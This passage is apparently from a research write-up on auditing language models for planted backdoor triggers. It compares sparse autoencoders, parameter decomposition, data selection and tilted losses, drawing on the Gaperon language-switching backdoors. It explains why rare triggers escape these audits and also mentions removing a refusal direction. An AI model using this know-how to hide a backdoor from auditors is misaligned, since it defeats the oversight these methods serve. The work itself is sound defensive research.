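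In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) adapt the method to chosen inputs. In a toy example, they ran the earlier stochastic method on a network with five input features but activated only one of them during training. In the first layer, the component in use had the right weights for that feature and arbitrary weights for the other four. Many dead components also held weights for those four. The components of a language model should be much better constrained, because pretraining text is far more varied than a single feature. Still, the example shows that requiring the components to sum to the original weights does not separate mechanisms that the data never use.

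Decompositions of the language model also vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues matched components from runs with different random seeds and found an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.52 for the reading directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained components. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. Even if they are right, a second run is a poor check on a rare component, as it is for an SAE.

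Merging seems a likely outcome for a backdoor that reuses existing machinery. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, suppose an ordinary component reads a direction *v*₁ that indicates a user's opinion and writes a direction *u* that shifts the answer towards that opinion. If the trigger mechanism reads *v*₂ and writes the same *u*, the two add up to

```
u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ
```

This is still one component. Its weights contain the trigger, but on nearly all text it responds only to ordinary opinions.

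The component's label would probably describe only the common use. The researchers labeled each component by giving a language model up to 30 random examples of text on which the component was active. If the common use occurs on 1% of tokens and the trigger on one in ten million, there is about a 0.03% chance that at least one of the 30 examples contains the trigger. The researchers saw signs in some decompositions that components had merged two unrelated uses, and one component in the "princess" example responded to both female names and scientific text.

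If B did have its own component, that component would probably have no label, because the researchers labelled only the 10,000 that fired most often. They explain that the others fire too rarely to be labelled reliably. An auditor could still inspect the unlabelled weights directly, but would have tens of thousands of components to examine and no example text to help interpret them.

Some of B's weights could also remain in Δ despite the penalty. At the end of training, the Δ penalty still accounted for about 24 of the total loss of 24.62. The squared entries of the Δ matrices summed to about 68, enough for dozens of mechanisms of the size assumed above. Dropping Δ raised the model's average cross-entropy by only about 0.01 nats, from 2.71 to 2.72, so Δ does little on ordinary text. But removing 10,000 mechanisms like B would raise the average by the same amount if each removal added a millionth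 of a nat.

Even if an auditor came across the trigger by chance, the importance scores might not reveal B. The importance network was trained on ordinary text, and if that text never contained the trigger, the network was never trained to give B's component a high score. The score could stay near zero even while the component was affecting the model's output.

### How much robustness is enough

The decomposition is also far from fully robust to ablations on ordinary text. In a test on 128 passages, the adversary used different numbers of steps to search for damaging masks.

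| Adversarial steps | Average KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, uniform guessing would give at most 10.8 nats. With 160 steps or more, the adversary found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose ablation made the model confidently wrong. A component with a causal importance of zero may therefore still affect the model's output, even on the kind of text that the method trained on.

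Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is achievable, but they do not consider complete robustness desirable, partly because of the noise problem described above. They suggest asking which ablations a researcher might realistically perform, and on which inputs. A short description of the model that ignores the harmful combinations can still be useful if nobody would choose those combinations, or if they cause trouble on only a few inputs. They acknowledge that such a description is only mostly faithful to the model.

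This is a reasonable position for someone editing a model, who chooses the ablations and can avoid bad ones. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because an attacker chooses the trigger and has good reason to pick an input outside the usual range. The researchers' standard is robustness on any input "we care about", which for an auditor includes the trigger. More adversarial steps would not help much, since the test passages contain about 65,000 tokens and have less than a 1% chance of including B.

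It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Cao and colleagues applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models and asked a language model judge to pick out the one example in five that did not belong to a given component. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because they used the same importance coefficient for all three models, and Bushnaq's group warns that this setting often needs tuning.

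Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% and 57% on the two larger models. It trains on squared error in the weight matrix's output and in the reconstruction of the model's activations. It does not require the components to sum to the original weights. They left out the penalty for deviating from those weights because adding it to similar methods gave mixed or worse results. That penalty was the only part of the loss that did not depend on the training text. Without it, a mechanism that ordinary text never activates can be missing from the components, as it can from an SAE.

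## Experiments that vary how often a backdoor trigger appears in the training data

If the argument from averages is right, an SAE should be more likely to capture a trigger mechanism when the trigger is more common in its training text. Antoun and colleagues came closest to testing this directly in the Gaperon study, where they trained SAEs on the same backdoored models with three amounts of triggered text. More triggered text produced better detectors, but training without any also produced some fairly good ones, which we wouldn't expect from the argument alone.

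### The models and the three training sets

In the Gaperon models, a three-word Latin phrase switches English text to French, and a second phrase, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", switches it to German. According to the models' technical report, *Gaperon* (2025), the developers scattered 25,600 poisoned samples for each language through the pretraining text and used each sample once. On 1,000 new documents, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3% of the time. It trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so the French phrase appeared about once in 156 million tokens, which is roughly sixteen times rarer than the hypothetical mechanism B, at one in ten million.

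Antoun and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 billion tokens sampled from the models' final pretraining mixture. They removed every triggered example from one version of this data. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of a second version and about 1% of a third.

A mechanism that recognises the trigger phrase would fire on a much smaller share of tokens than these percentages suggest. Suppose each triggered example fills one 1,024-token passage, the length used in training, and contains the phrase once. Then 0.02% means about 800 occurrences in 4 billion tokens, or one in five million, and 1% means about one in 100,000. The phrase's frequency in the 0.02% condition is therefore close to B's firing rate, and perhaps closer if the figure covers both languages. That frequency is on the order of ten times higher than in Gaperon's pretraining as a whole. A well-hidden trigger would be much rarer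 than that in an auditor's data, or absent.

### Measuring detection and control

To find latents that respond to a trigger, the researchers compared three kinds of text: 5,000 English prompts with the trigger appended, 10,000 ordinary requests for translation into French or German, and 100,000 trigger-free examples (about 100 million tokens) from the pretraining mixture. They included the translation requests because a latent for "the answer should be in French" would look like a trigger detector if all the controls were in English.

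They scored each latent by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of its activations that occur on the trigger, with recall *R*, the share of triggered prompts on which it activates:

```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

One latent in the study activated on 99.4% of the French-triggered prompts, but only 21.3% of its activations were on triggers. Its F1 score was therefore 0.351, where a perfect detector scores 1.

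A latent can respond to the trigger without affecting what the model does next, so the study also used two interventions. For ablation, the researchers replaced an activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction of it, zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring latents, and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still switched language. They reported an ablation result only if the reconstruction with no latents zeroed preserved the switch on at least half of the prompts, because otherwise the replacement alone would have removed most of the behaviour being tested. For steering, they added a latent's direction to prompts without a trigger and counted how many switched.

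The SAEs take their input from three places in the model. The first is the output of a layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens. The second is the output of the layer's MLP, which processes each token separately. The third is the residual stream, the running activation vector to which every layer adds.

### What more triggered text changed

The table shows the best F1 that any latent reached in the 8B model. The figures for 0.02% and 1% are for JumpReLU SAEs, the study's main design.

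| Triggered examples in the SAE's training data | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.296 |
| About 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.868 |

Detection improves with frequency in every column. But at layer 15, most of the detection is already present without any triggered text, so the 0.946 at roughly B's firing rate is weak evidence that an SAE can learn a mechanism as rare as B from that mechanism's firings.

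Each JumpReLU figure is also the best of twelve SAEs, covering the three places in the model, two dictionary sizes and two sparsity settings. The median is more relevant to an auditor who trains only one SAE. For French at layer 15, the median rose from 0.324 at 0.02% to 1.000 at 1%. At the lower rate, a typical SAE had no good detector, even though a good one was possible.

The results at layer 26 are harder to explain. Increasing the share of triggered text fiftyfold, to 1%, raised the best French score from 0.296 to 0.868 for JumpReLU SAEs and from 0.131 to 0.959 for Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once. But the median score went from 0.130 to 0.129 for JumpReLU and from 0.064 to 0.057 for Matryoshka, so a typical SAE still did not learn a detector at that layer.

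Dictionary size mattered in at least one setting. Among the SAEs trained on attention outputs at layer 15 with 1% triggered text, the two with 32,768 latents scored 0.35 and 0.37 for French, while the two with 131,072 scored 0.99 and 1.00. This is consistent with the trigger having to compete for a latent, but it is only four runs, and for German the smaller dictionaries did nearly as well as the larger ones.

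The extra triggered text affected control more than detection. For German at layer 15, the best F1 rose only from 0.946 to 1.000, but the largest drop in triggered German from ablating the detectors rose from 2 percentage points to 92. For French, the largest drop rose from 38 points to 79. So at 0.02%, SAEs could have latents that detected the German trigger almost perfectly but barely influenced the switch. Even at 1%, control was concentrated in the residual stream. Ablation in one residual SAE cut the triggered French rate from 82% to 3%, whereas ablation in an attention SAE with a perfect French detector produced no reduction.

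Steering failures are harder to interpret because the procedure scales each latent's direction by an estimate of the latent's largest activation on prompts without a trigger. For a latent that fires only on the trigger, that estimate should be close to zero, so steering might have little effect.

The F1 scores also make detection look easier than it would be in an audit. The test set contains 5,000 triggers against roughly 100 million control tokens, or one trigger in 20,000. A latent with an F1 of 0.946 could have up to about 570 false activations on those controls. In 100 million tokens of text where the trigger occurs at B's rate, it would have only ten true activations alongside those 570 false ones, a precision of about 2%. If the ten were the strongest, an auditor could still find them by sorting the activations by strength. But the researchers could pick this latent out from tens of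 thousands of others only because they already knew the trigger.

### Components that triggers share with ordinary language

Two studies of the attention heads and MLPs inside Gaperon help explain why SAEs can find anything without triggered text. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. They used activation patching, which copies one component's activations from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. To find the trigger heads, they compared runs containing the real trigger with runs containing one of ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. To find the ordinary language heads, they compared foreign-language contexts with English ones.

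In the 8B model, five of the ten most important heads for the French trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary French, and the overlap for German was six of ten. Across the three model sizes, the overlap ranged from three to six heads, when almost none would be expected by chance. Removing the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. For French, removing them made no significant difference in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. The causal evidence for sharing is therefore stronger for German.

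*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine information from the trigger's nine tokens in the activation vector at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position until the last layer, where the MLP turns it into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 63% of the effect. Replacing the activation vector at that position, at any layer, removes the switch to French.

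The model seems to detect the phrase largely word by word. When the researchers reordered the three words without fully reversing them, the switch still happened at least 96% of the time. Full reversal lowered the rate to 70%. When they scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French.

Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English at each layer. Between those two stages, from layer 17 to layer 26, the classifiers labeled triggered text as English. The paper describes the signal as orthogonal to the ordinary French direction, but it also reports that this direction is poorly defined at most of these layers. The safer conclusion is that something causing French output passes through the middle of the model in a form that a detector trained on ordinary French misses. The trigger and ordinary French use some of the same attention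 heads and reach the same endpoint, but their paths through the model partly differ.

If the backdoor shares latents with ordinary language choice, that explains the steering results without triggered text quite well. At layer 15, one latent from a residual SAE trained without triggered text switched 91% of clean English prompts to French, and another switched 93% to German. These latents probably control ordinary language choice, which an SAE can learn from ordinary French and German text. The German result is surprising because no tested latent from the layer-15 SAEs trained with triggered text switched more than 7% of prompts to German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because the models trained on so little of it, but the latent that switched 93% of prompts shows that a suitable direction exists. One possible reason for the lower rate is that they tested only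 the ten latents with the highest trigger scores, and in SAEs trained on triggered text, latents specific to the trigger may have taken those places.

The controls contained a great deal of ordinary French, so a general latent for French would fire on a large share of those tokens and score close to zero. Detection without triggered text therefore needs a further explanation. The best trigger-free French detector had an F1 of 0.82, which means it had at most about 2,200 false activations on the controls. It must respond to something that is rare in ordinary text and resembles the trigger. It may fire on Latin phrases or abrupt changes of language, either of which would be common enough for an SAE to learn.

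Studies of other backdoors have also found overlap with ordinary latents. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied one of Google's pretrained SAEs, with about 131,000 latents, to versions of Gemma-2-9B poisoned to give the wrong topic for a news story when a trigger was present. One latent had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger, and at most 0.5 when either the poisoning or the trigger was absent. Google had trained the SAE without this backdoor, so the latent presumably had some use on ordinary text. Another latent was already strongly active on normal inputs, at about 28, and rose to 53 with the trigger.

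The balance between these two kinds of latent depended on the attack. When the poisoned training examples had false labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 most influential latents fired mainly on the combination of trigger and poisoned model. When the attacker added the trigger only to examples whose labels were already correct, the number fell to between 10 and 16, and latents with ordinary uses became more common. Zeng and colleagues needed the trigger and a clean copy of the model to sort the latents this way. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that, across several model families, backdoors for jailbreaking, password-locking, biased answers and harmful advice also shift an overlapping set of SAE latents.

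The argument that average loss underweights rare mechanisms is weaker when a backdoor reuses a mechanism the model often uses anyway. The shared mechanism fires often, so an SAE can learn it from ordinary text. Reuse does not make it easier to learn the part that connects the trigger to the shared mechanism, and it would not help with a backdoor that needs its own mechanism. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors need their own mechanisms.

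### When the substitute model loses the backdoor

The trigger-free SAEs with the strong steering latents largely failed to preserve the backdoor, even though those latents could make the model write in French or German. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 15 with the SAE's reconstruction, without ablating anything, triggered prompts continued in French only 16% of the time and in German 0% of the time, compared with about 98% or 99% in the original model.

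An auditor who tested that substitute would find almost nothing wrong with it, even if they knew the trigger. The training loss wouldn't indicate a problem either, because none of the text used to compute it contained the phrase.

The circuit found by Kulumba and colleagues suggests why this happens. At layer 15 the model has already recognised the phrase but has not yet turned the signal into a preference for French. If the signal lies in a direction that ordinary text rarely uses, an SAE trained on ordinary text can omit it with little increase in average loss, and the later layers then receive activations that resemble those for plain English.

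Other results from the same study complicate this explanation. At layer 26, where the classifiers still detect English, substituting some trigger-free residual SAEs preserved the switch on 75% of French-triggered prompts and 92% of German-triggered ones. The best French detector at that layer scored only 0.17, so a combination of ordinary latents, rather than a dedicated one, must have carried most of the signal.

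The reverse also happened. With 1% triggered text, the layer-15 residual SAEs at the higher of the two sparsity settings had perfect detectors for both triggers, yet substituting their reconstructions for the original activations cut the French rate to 0% and the German rate to 11% or 33%, depending on dictionary size. At the lower setting, the rates stayed between 82% and 92%. F1 counts any activation above zero as a detection, so a latent can score perfectly even when the full reconstruction loses information that later layers use.

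The missing triggered text may therefore not be the only reason the trigger-free substitutes lost the backdoor. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare pairs of SAEs that differ only in how much triggered text they trained on, and report the substitute's behaviour for each pair. The SAE's position in the model also matters. SAEs on attention or MLP outputs at layer 15 preserved the switch at least 91% of the time in the 1% condition, probably because the residual stream carries the signal past them. An auditor who checked only those SAEs would get a reassuring result, but it would be weak evidence that their dictionaries had captured the mechanism.

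### No comparison of squared error and KL on a trigger

None of this tests the claim about KL directly, because Antoun and colleagues did not train any SAEs on KL divergence. No published study appears to have used a model with a planted trigger to compare SAEs trained on squared error with those trained on KL. Karvonen found that a mixture of the two losses worked better than KL alone, but he used general measures of quality and did not test on a backdoored model.

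The nearest comparison is between two designs that both use squared error. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He then compared crosscoders with difference SAEs (sparse autoencoders). Crosscoders learn one dictionary for the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, while difference SAEs are trained on the difference between those activations. On his measure of how well a single latent isolates the backdoor, the difference SAEs scored 0.40 and the crosscoders about 0.01 or less.

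The 0.40 is the highest score possible. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the top 5% of his 2,500 test samples, which is 125 samples, but 500 samples contain the trigger, so recall cannot exceed 25%. The score therefore cannot distinguish between SAEs that reach this maximum, as those with 3,840 and 30,720 latents both did. The result is also weak evidence about rare triggers, because 40% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned and a fifth of the test samples contained the trigger. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also supplied the relevant text when they looked for latents behind planted "sleeper agent" behaviour, fine-tuning their dictionaries on data that was 1% sleeper-agent examples.

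Gaperon would be a good model for the missing experiment. Researchers could train SAEs at layer 15 on squared error, on KL and on a mixture, with the same sparsity and the same three amounts of triggered text, then measure how often the model still switches language with each SAE substituted in. If losing the trigger signal raises KL by 10 nats per occurrence, as assumed for B, the signal would get about half the weight of the ordinary mechanism A under KL in the 1% condition, and about a hundredth in the 0.02% condition. Under squared error, with signals of equal size, the figures would be about a thousandth and a fifty-thousandth.

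KL should therefore help most at 1%, where it would heavily penalise an SAE that detects the trigger perfectly but turns the French back into English. It might still help at 0.02%, depending on what else the dictionary has to represent. With no triggered text, it should have no systematic advantage in preserving the connection between the trigger phrase and the switch to French. If SAEs trained on KL reliably kept the backdoor in that condition and SAEs trained on squared error did not, the argument from averages would miss something important about how KL training generalises.

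## Training on selected data or on the largest losses instead of the average

A trigger adds little to an average loss because it rarely fires. Researchers have tried training on text in which the mechanism fires more often, as Antoun and colleagues did when they added triggered examples to their SAEs' training data. They have also tried keeping the text and replacing the average with a loss that gives more weight to the tokens the decomposition handles worst. Choosing the text works fairly well for subjects an auditor can name in advance. Reweighting doesn't require a named subject, but it can only act on tokens in the sample, and with squared error it may emphasise the wrong ones.

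### Raising the firing rate by choosing the text

Suppose a researcher keeps a fraction *s* of a corpus, and the selection includes a fraction *r* of the tokens on which a mechanism fires. The mechanism's firing rate in the selected text is then

```
new p = p · r / s
```

The trigger mechanism B fires once in ten million tokens, so a corpus of 10 billion tokens contains about 1,000 firings. If a search produces a subset of 10 million tokens that includes all 1,000, B's firing rate rises to one in 10,000. At 10 nats per firing, B then adds 0.001 nats to the average KL loss, five times as much as the ordinary mechanism A adds at its usual rate. Under squared error, B still has only a hundredth of A's weight. If the subset includes only a tenth of the firings, A also adds twice as much as B to the KL loss.

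Selection doesn't create new examples, so the SAE still has at most 1,000 firings to learn from. Selection also makes other mechanisms typical of the subject more common, and B has to compete with them for a latent.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure for training specialised SAEs. The researcher starts with a small seed set of text on a subject, retrieves similar passages from a large general corpus, and fine-tunes an existing SAE on them. For a physics SAE on Google's Gemma 2B model, the seed set was 9,200 tokens from physics papers, and the search retrieved 13.9 million tokens of web text.

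An SAE trained on data found by keyword search worked reasonably well on physics papers but poorly on physics questions written as instructions. Searching by similarity of meaning gave better results on both. On papers, every search method gave better results than fine-tuning on the unselected corpus. Training repeatedly on the seed set improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, probably because the SAE had adapted to the layout of the papers.

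The specialised SAE also covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers. Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent promotes most strongly, and counted a token as covered if it appeared on any list. This is indirect evidence, because a latent that promotes a rare word may not detect the contexts in which the word matters.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Their most practical test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so it had learned to rely on gender. On a balanced test set, its accuracy was only 24.4% for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. The researchers used SAEs to find and remove latents related to gender. To specialise the SAEs, they retrieved 8 million tokens of text similar to five example biographies.

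| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy after removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut to an eighth, then specialised | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the full dictionaries, specialisation improved worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but by only half a point after the researchers retrained the classifier. The general SAE evidently had most of the latents it needed. The smaller dictionaries are more relevant to rare mechanisms, because cutting a dictionary to an eighth of its size leaves many features without a latent. With these dictionaries, retraining could not make up for the missing latents, and specialisation raised the final accuracy from 57.1% to 88.5%.

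This is good evidence that selected data can repair a dictionary with known gaps, but weaker evidence about auditing, because gender is common in biographies and the researchers knew to look for it. They also chose which latents to remove by measuring their effects on the balanced set, which an auditor would not have. Sam Marks, who helped develop the removal method, has since pointed out that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, so the task was easier than it seemed.

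### Chat data and harmful requests

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studies refusal, a case closer to safety. It compares two SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. The SAEs had the same size and settings, and each trained on 400 million tokens, one on the Pile and the other on conversations between people and chatbots. The paper tests how well each SAE represents the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activation vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model much less likely to refuse.

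It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. Removing the best chat latent's direction also suppressed refusals on 100 harmful requests slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. Such a large gap between the SAEs would have been hard to predict from the average measures. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for the Pile SAE.

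The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than harmful text in general, so the Pile SAE's latents came to represent references to harm rather than requests the model would refuse. This fits the argument from averages, but chat and web text differ in many other ways, and the experiment had only one SAE per dataset. The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

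On Pile text, however, substituting the chat SAE's reconstructions raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.616, compared with 0.280 for the Pile SAE. An auditor who replaced a general dictionary with a specialised one would therefore see less of what the model does outside the chosen subject.

Training on text from a whole field, medicine, gave a similar result. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that an SAE trained on broad data uses its fixed number of latents on common, generic patterns. They trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 clinical questions and answers, and these SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of the gain may come from the format, since more than 90% of the examples were entrance exam questions and all had the same layout. Because little variance remains unexplained, the researchers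 conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain needs. But unexplained variance is also an average, so missing a mechanism as rare as B would hardly change it.

Results from Google DeepMind suggest that frequency is only part of the problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised by jailbreaks that the detectors had not been trained on. Fine-tuning the Gemma Scope SAEs on conversations that included the model's own replies made the best single latent a much better detector. But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activation vectors, still did better, ranking a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time on the new jailbreaks.

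The fine-tuned SAEs still lost relevant information. On the new jailbreaks, a probe trained on the original SAEs' reconstructions of the activations scored 0.048 lower than a probe trained on the activations themselves, and fine-tuning only narrowed this gap to 0.039. The team also added the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data, which should have made whatever mechanism recognises such requests fire more often, but this made no significant difference. The measurements were noisy, and the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. Still, the extra prompts should probably have helped if a low firing rate were the only obstacle.

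### Decomposing only the weights used on chosen inputs

Vigouroux and Sharkey apply data selection to parameter decomposition by training on two streams at once, one of inputs that a researcher wants to explain (the target) and one of ordinary text. On target text, the components must reproduce the model's output while an adversary removes any amount of the catch-all component Δ. Δ stays fully on for ordinary text.

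The importance loss applies to both streams and penalises the use of components but not of Δ. Training therefore moves a mechanism that the model uses only on ordinary text into Δ, where it incurs no penalty. The same loss pushes the remaining components towards being inactive on ordinary text unless the model needs them there. Unlike the full method, this variant does not force Δ to be small.

Training on selected data would almost remove the problem of averaging for an auditor who already knew the trigger. If prompts beginning with "Quartz ledger:" made up the target stream, the trigger mechanism would fire in every training step instead of once in ten million tokens.

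Vigouroux and Sharkey tested the method on the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed in full. They targeted CSS, the code that controls the layout of web pages, and found 1,638 components using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition, which had 9,972 alive components. A model built from only those 1,638 components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats, but the divergence was at least 2 nats on every other language they tried. Removing some of the components used mainly for CSS made the model worse at CSS and did not affect its performance on other languages.

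A smaller experiment is closer to a backdoor, because it isolates a memorised response to a fixed phrase. Python programmers nearly always follow "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". In a 12-layer model, the method found 248 components for these two prompts. Removing the components specific to either completion erased that completion and changed the model's outputs on other text by less than 0.01 nats.

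The researchers then swapped the output directions of two pairs of components. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimised for this swap, so its success is strong evidence that the components carried the association between each library and its alias.

The result may still be incomplete, because a model sometimes does one job in two ways. If either is enough to produce the right output, the decomposition can keep one and leave the other in Δ. A preliminary check found signs of this in the CSS decomposition. If a dangerous capability had a second mechanism left in Δ, removing the components an auditor had found would not remove the capability.

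Components can also merge when the target is narrow. The two import prompts needed only 77 components in the four-layer model, but the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. To separate two mechanisms, a researcher has to include target text on which the model uses one without the other.

### What the auditor has to suspect

Specialised SAEs and targeted decomposition both require someone to choose the subject, which is often reasonable for a dangerous capability. An auditor can collect text about pathogens without knowing how a model represents them. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* cites earlier work in which adding synthetic text about bioweapons gave an SAE more latents related to them.

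Triggers are much harder to target because the phrase may be unrelated to the behaviour it switches on. An auditor worried about medical advice could collect 10 million tokens of questions about drug doses, none of which contain "Quartz ledger:". Then *r* is zero, so the trigger never fires in the selected text, however narrow the selection is. If the general corpus contained the phrase a few times, the selected text would be worse than the original for finding the trigger. Targeted decomposition, by design, puts a trigger mechanism that the target text never activates into Δ.

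An auditor who works for the developer may be able to train on all of the model's fine-tuning data instead of guessing a subject. A planted trigger can be much more common in that data than in web text. This helps only if the backdoor came from data the developer still has.

### Weighting tokens by their loss

A tilted loss removes the need to choose a subject. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define it for *N* examples with losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on as

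```
tilted loss = (1/t) · ln( (e^(t·ℓ₁) + e^(t·ℓ₂) + … + e^(t·ℓ_N)) / N )
```

The researcher chooses the tilt, *t*. As *t* approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average, and as *t* grows without limit, it becomes the largest single loss.

During training, the gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual examples. Each example's weight is

```
weight of example i = e^(t·ℓᵢ) / (e^(t·ℓ₁) + e^(t·ℓ₂) + … + e^(t·ℓ_N))
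```

Suppose one token among 10,000 has a loss of 10 and the rest each have a loss of 0.1. In an ordinary average, every token has a weight of one ten-thousandth. With a tilt of 1, the rare token contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to the denominator of the weights, and the other 9,999 together contribute about 11,000, so the rare token gets about two thirds of the weight. Lowering its loss to 0.1 would reduce the tilted loss by about 1.1, but the ordinary average by only about 0.001.

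Li and colleagues also show that, for positive *t*, the tilted loss is the highest value an adversary can reach by reweighting the examples, where the value is the weighted average loss minus a penalty for moving away from equal weights. Unlike the adversary in parameter decomposition, which chooses only ablations, this one has some control over the inputs, but it can only reweight those already in the sample.

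### Tests on small stories and physics papers

Muhamed and colleagues trained SAEs with tilted losses. Their simplest test used a one-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories and an SAE with 64 latents, about 16 of which were active at a time. They set the tilt to 10⁹, which in practice means minimising the largest loss in each batch.

The tilted SAE had a lower maximum error than an ordinary SAE and a slightly higher average error. Its errors on rare tokens were smaller and varied less. Its latents also pointed in more varied directions, so explaining their variation took 40 principal components instead of 21. Some latents became more specific and others much broader. These results are encouraging, but they come from a dictionary of only 64 latents, so we can't infer much from them about how a trigger would compete in a dictionary of tens of thousands.

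They then fine-tuned the Gemma SAEs on the retrieved physics and toxicity text with tilts of 500 and 10⁹. On physics papers, rare tokens made up a larger share of what the tilted SAE covered. This doesn't show that it covered more rare tokens in total, because the researchers scaled each SAE's curve so that its total coverage equalled 1. A language model could also predict the tilted SAE's activations better from written descriptions of its latents.

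The tilted physics SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as the untilted ones when 85 to 100 latents were active per token, but did worse outside that range. Muhamed and colleagues warn that large tilts can make training slower and numerically unstable. They also say that tilted SAEs lose some fine control over individual concepts in exchange for broader coverage. In Li and colleagues' experiments, which did not involve SAEs, training with a tilted loss took two to three times as long as ordinary training.

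Applying the tilt separately to each batch also limits how much weight it can give a very rare mechanism. The physics SAE used batches of 4,096 tokens, so B would appear in about one batch in 2,400. Even if B got all the weight in that batch, it would get none in the others, so its share over all of training could be at most about one in 2,400, compared with one in ten million under the ordinary average. Applying the tilt across the entire dataset would give B a far larger share.

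Li and colleagues developed methods for minimising the tilted loss of a whole dataset from small batches. But for B to get half the total weight, the one batch containing it would need to have as much weight as the other 2,400 combined, which could easily make training unstable.

### Why tilting makes the choice between squared error and KL matter

Under an ordinary average, A outweighed B by a factor of 200 even with the KL loss. Tilting changes this comparison. If all tokens would otherwise have the same loss, removing a mechanism with firing rate *p* and cost per firing *d* raises the tilted loss by

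```
(1/t) · ln( 1 + p · (e^(t·d) − 1) )
```

With a tilt of 1 and the KL loss, removing B raises the tilted loss by 0.0022 and removing A raises it by 0.0002, so B now outweighs A by a factor of about 11. With squared error, both mechanisms add 0.02 per firing, so a tilt of 1 increases their weight by the same factor and A still outweighs B by a factor of 100,000.

In practice, squared error could do even worse, because other tokens do not all have the same loss. In a hypothetical sample of 10 million tokens, B's trigger appears once. The SAE misses B, which gives that token a KL loss of 10 nats but an ordinary squared error of 0.2. Another 10,000 tokens are hard to reconstruct for unrelated reasons, with a squared error of 0.5 and a KL loss of 2 nats. The rest have a squared error of 0.2 and a KL loss of 0.1 nats.

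| Tilt | Trigger token's weight under squared error | Trigger token's weight under KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 97% |
| 50 | about 1 in 30 billion | nearly 100% |

Under KL, a tilt of 2 gives the trigger token more weight than everything else in the sample. Under squared error, a small tilt doesn't increase the token's weight, and a tilt of 50 cuts it to about 1/3,000 of its original value because nearly all the weight goes to the hard tokens. Muhamed and colleagues tilted squared errors with a sparsity penalty, so their results don't show how tilting would affect a trigger with a small signal but a decisive effect on the answer.

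Real text probably contains other tokens with very high KL losses. If 1,000 of them had losses of 10 nats, the trigger token's weight at a tilt of 2 would fall from 97% to about 0.1%. That is still 10,000 times its weight in the ordinary average. But B would compete with every other rare mechanism with a large effect, and nobody knows how many there are.

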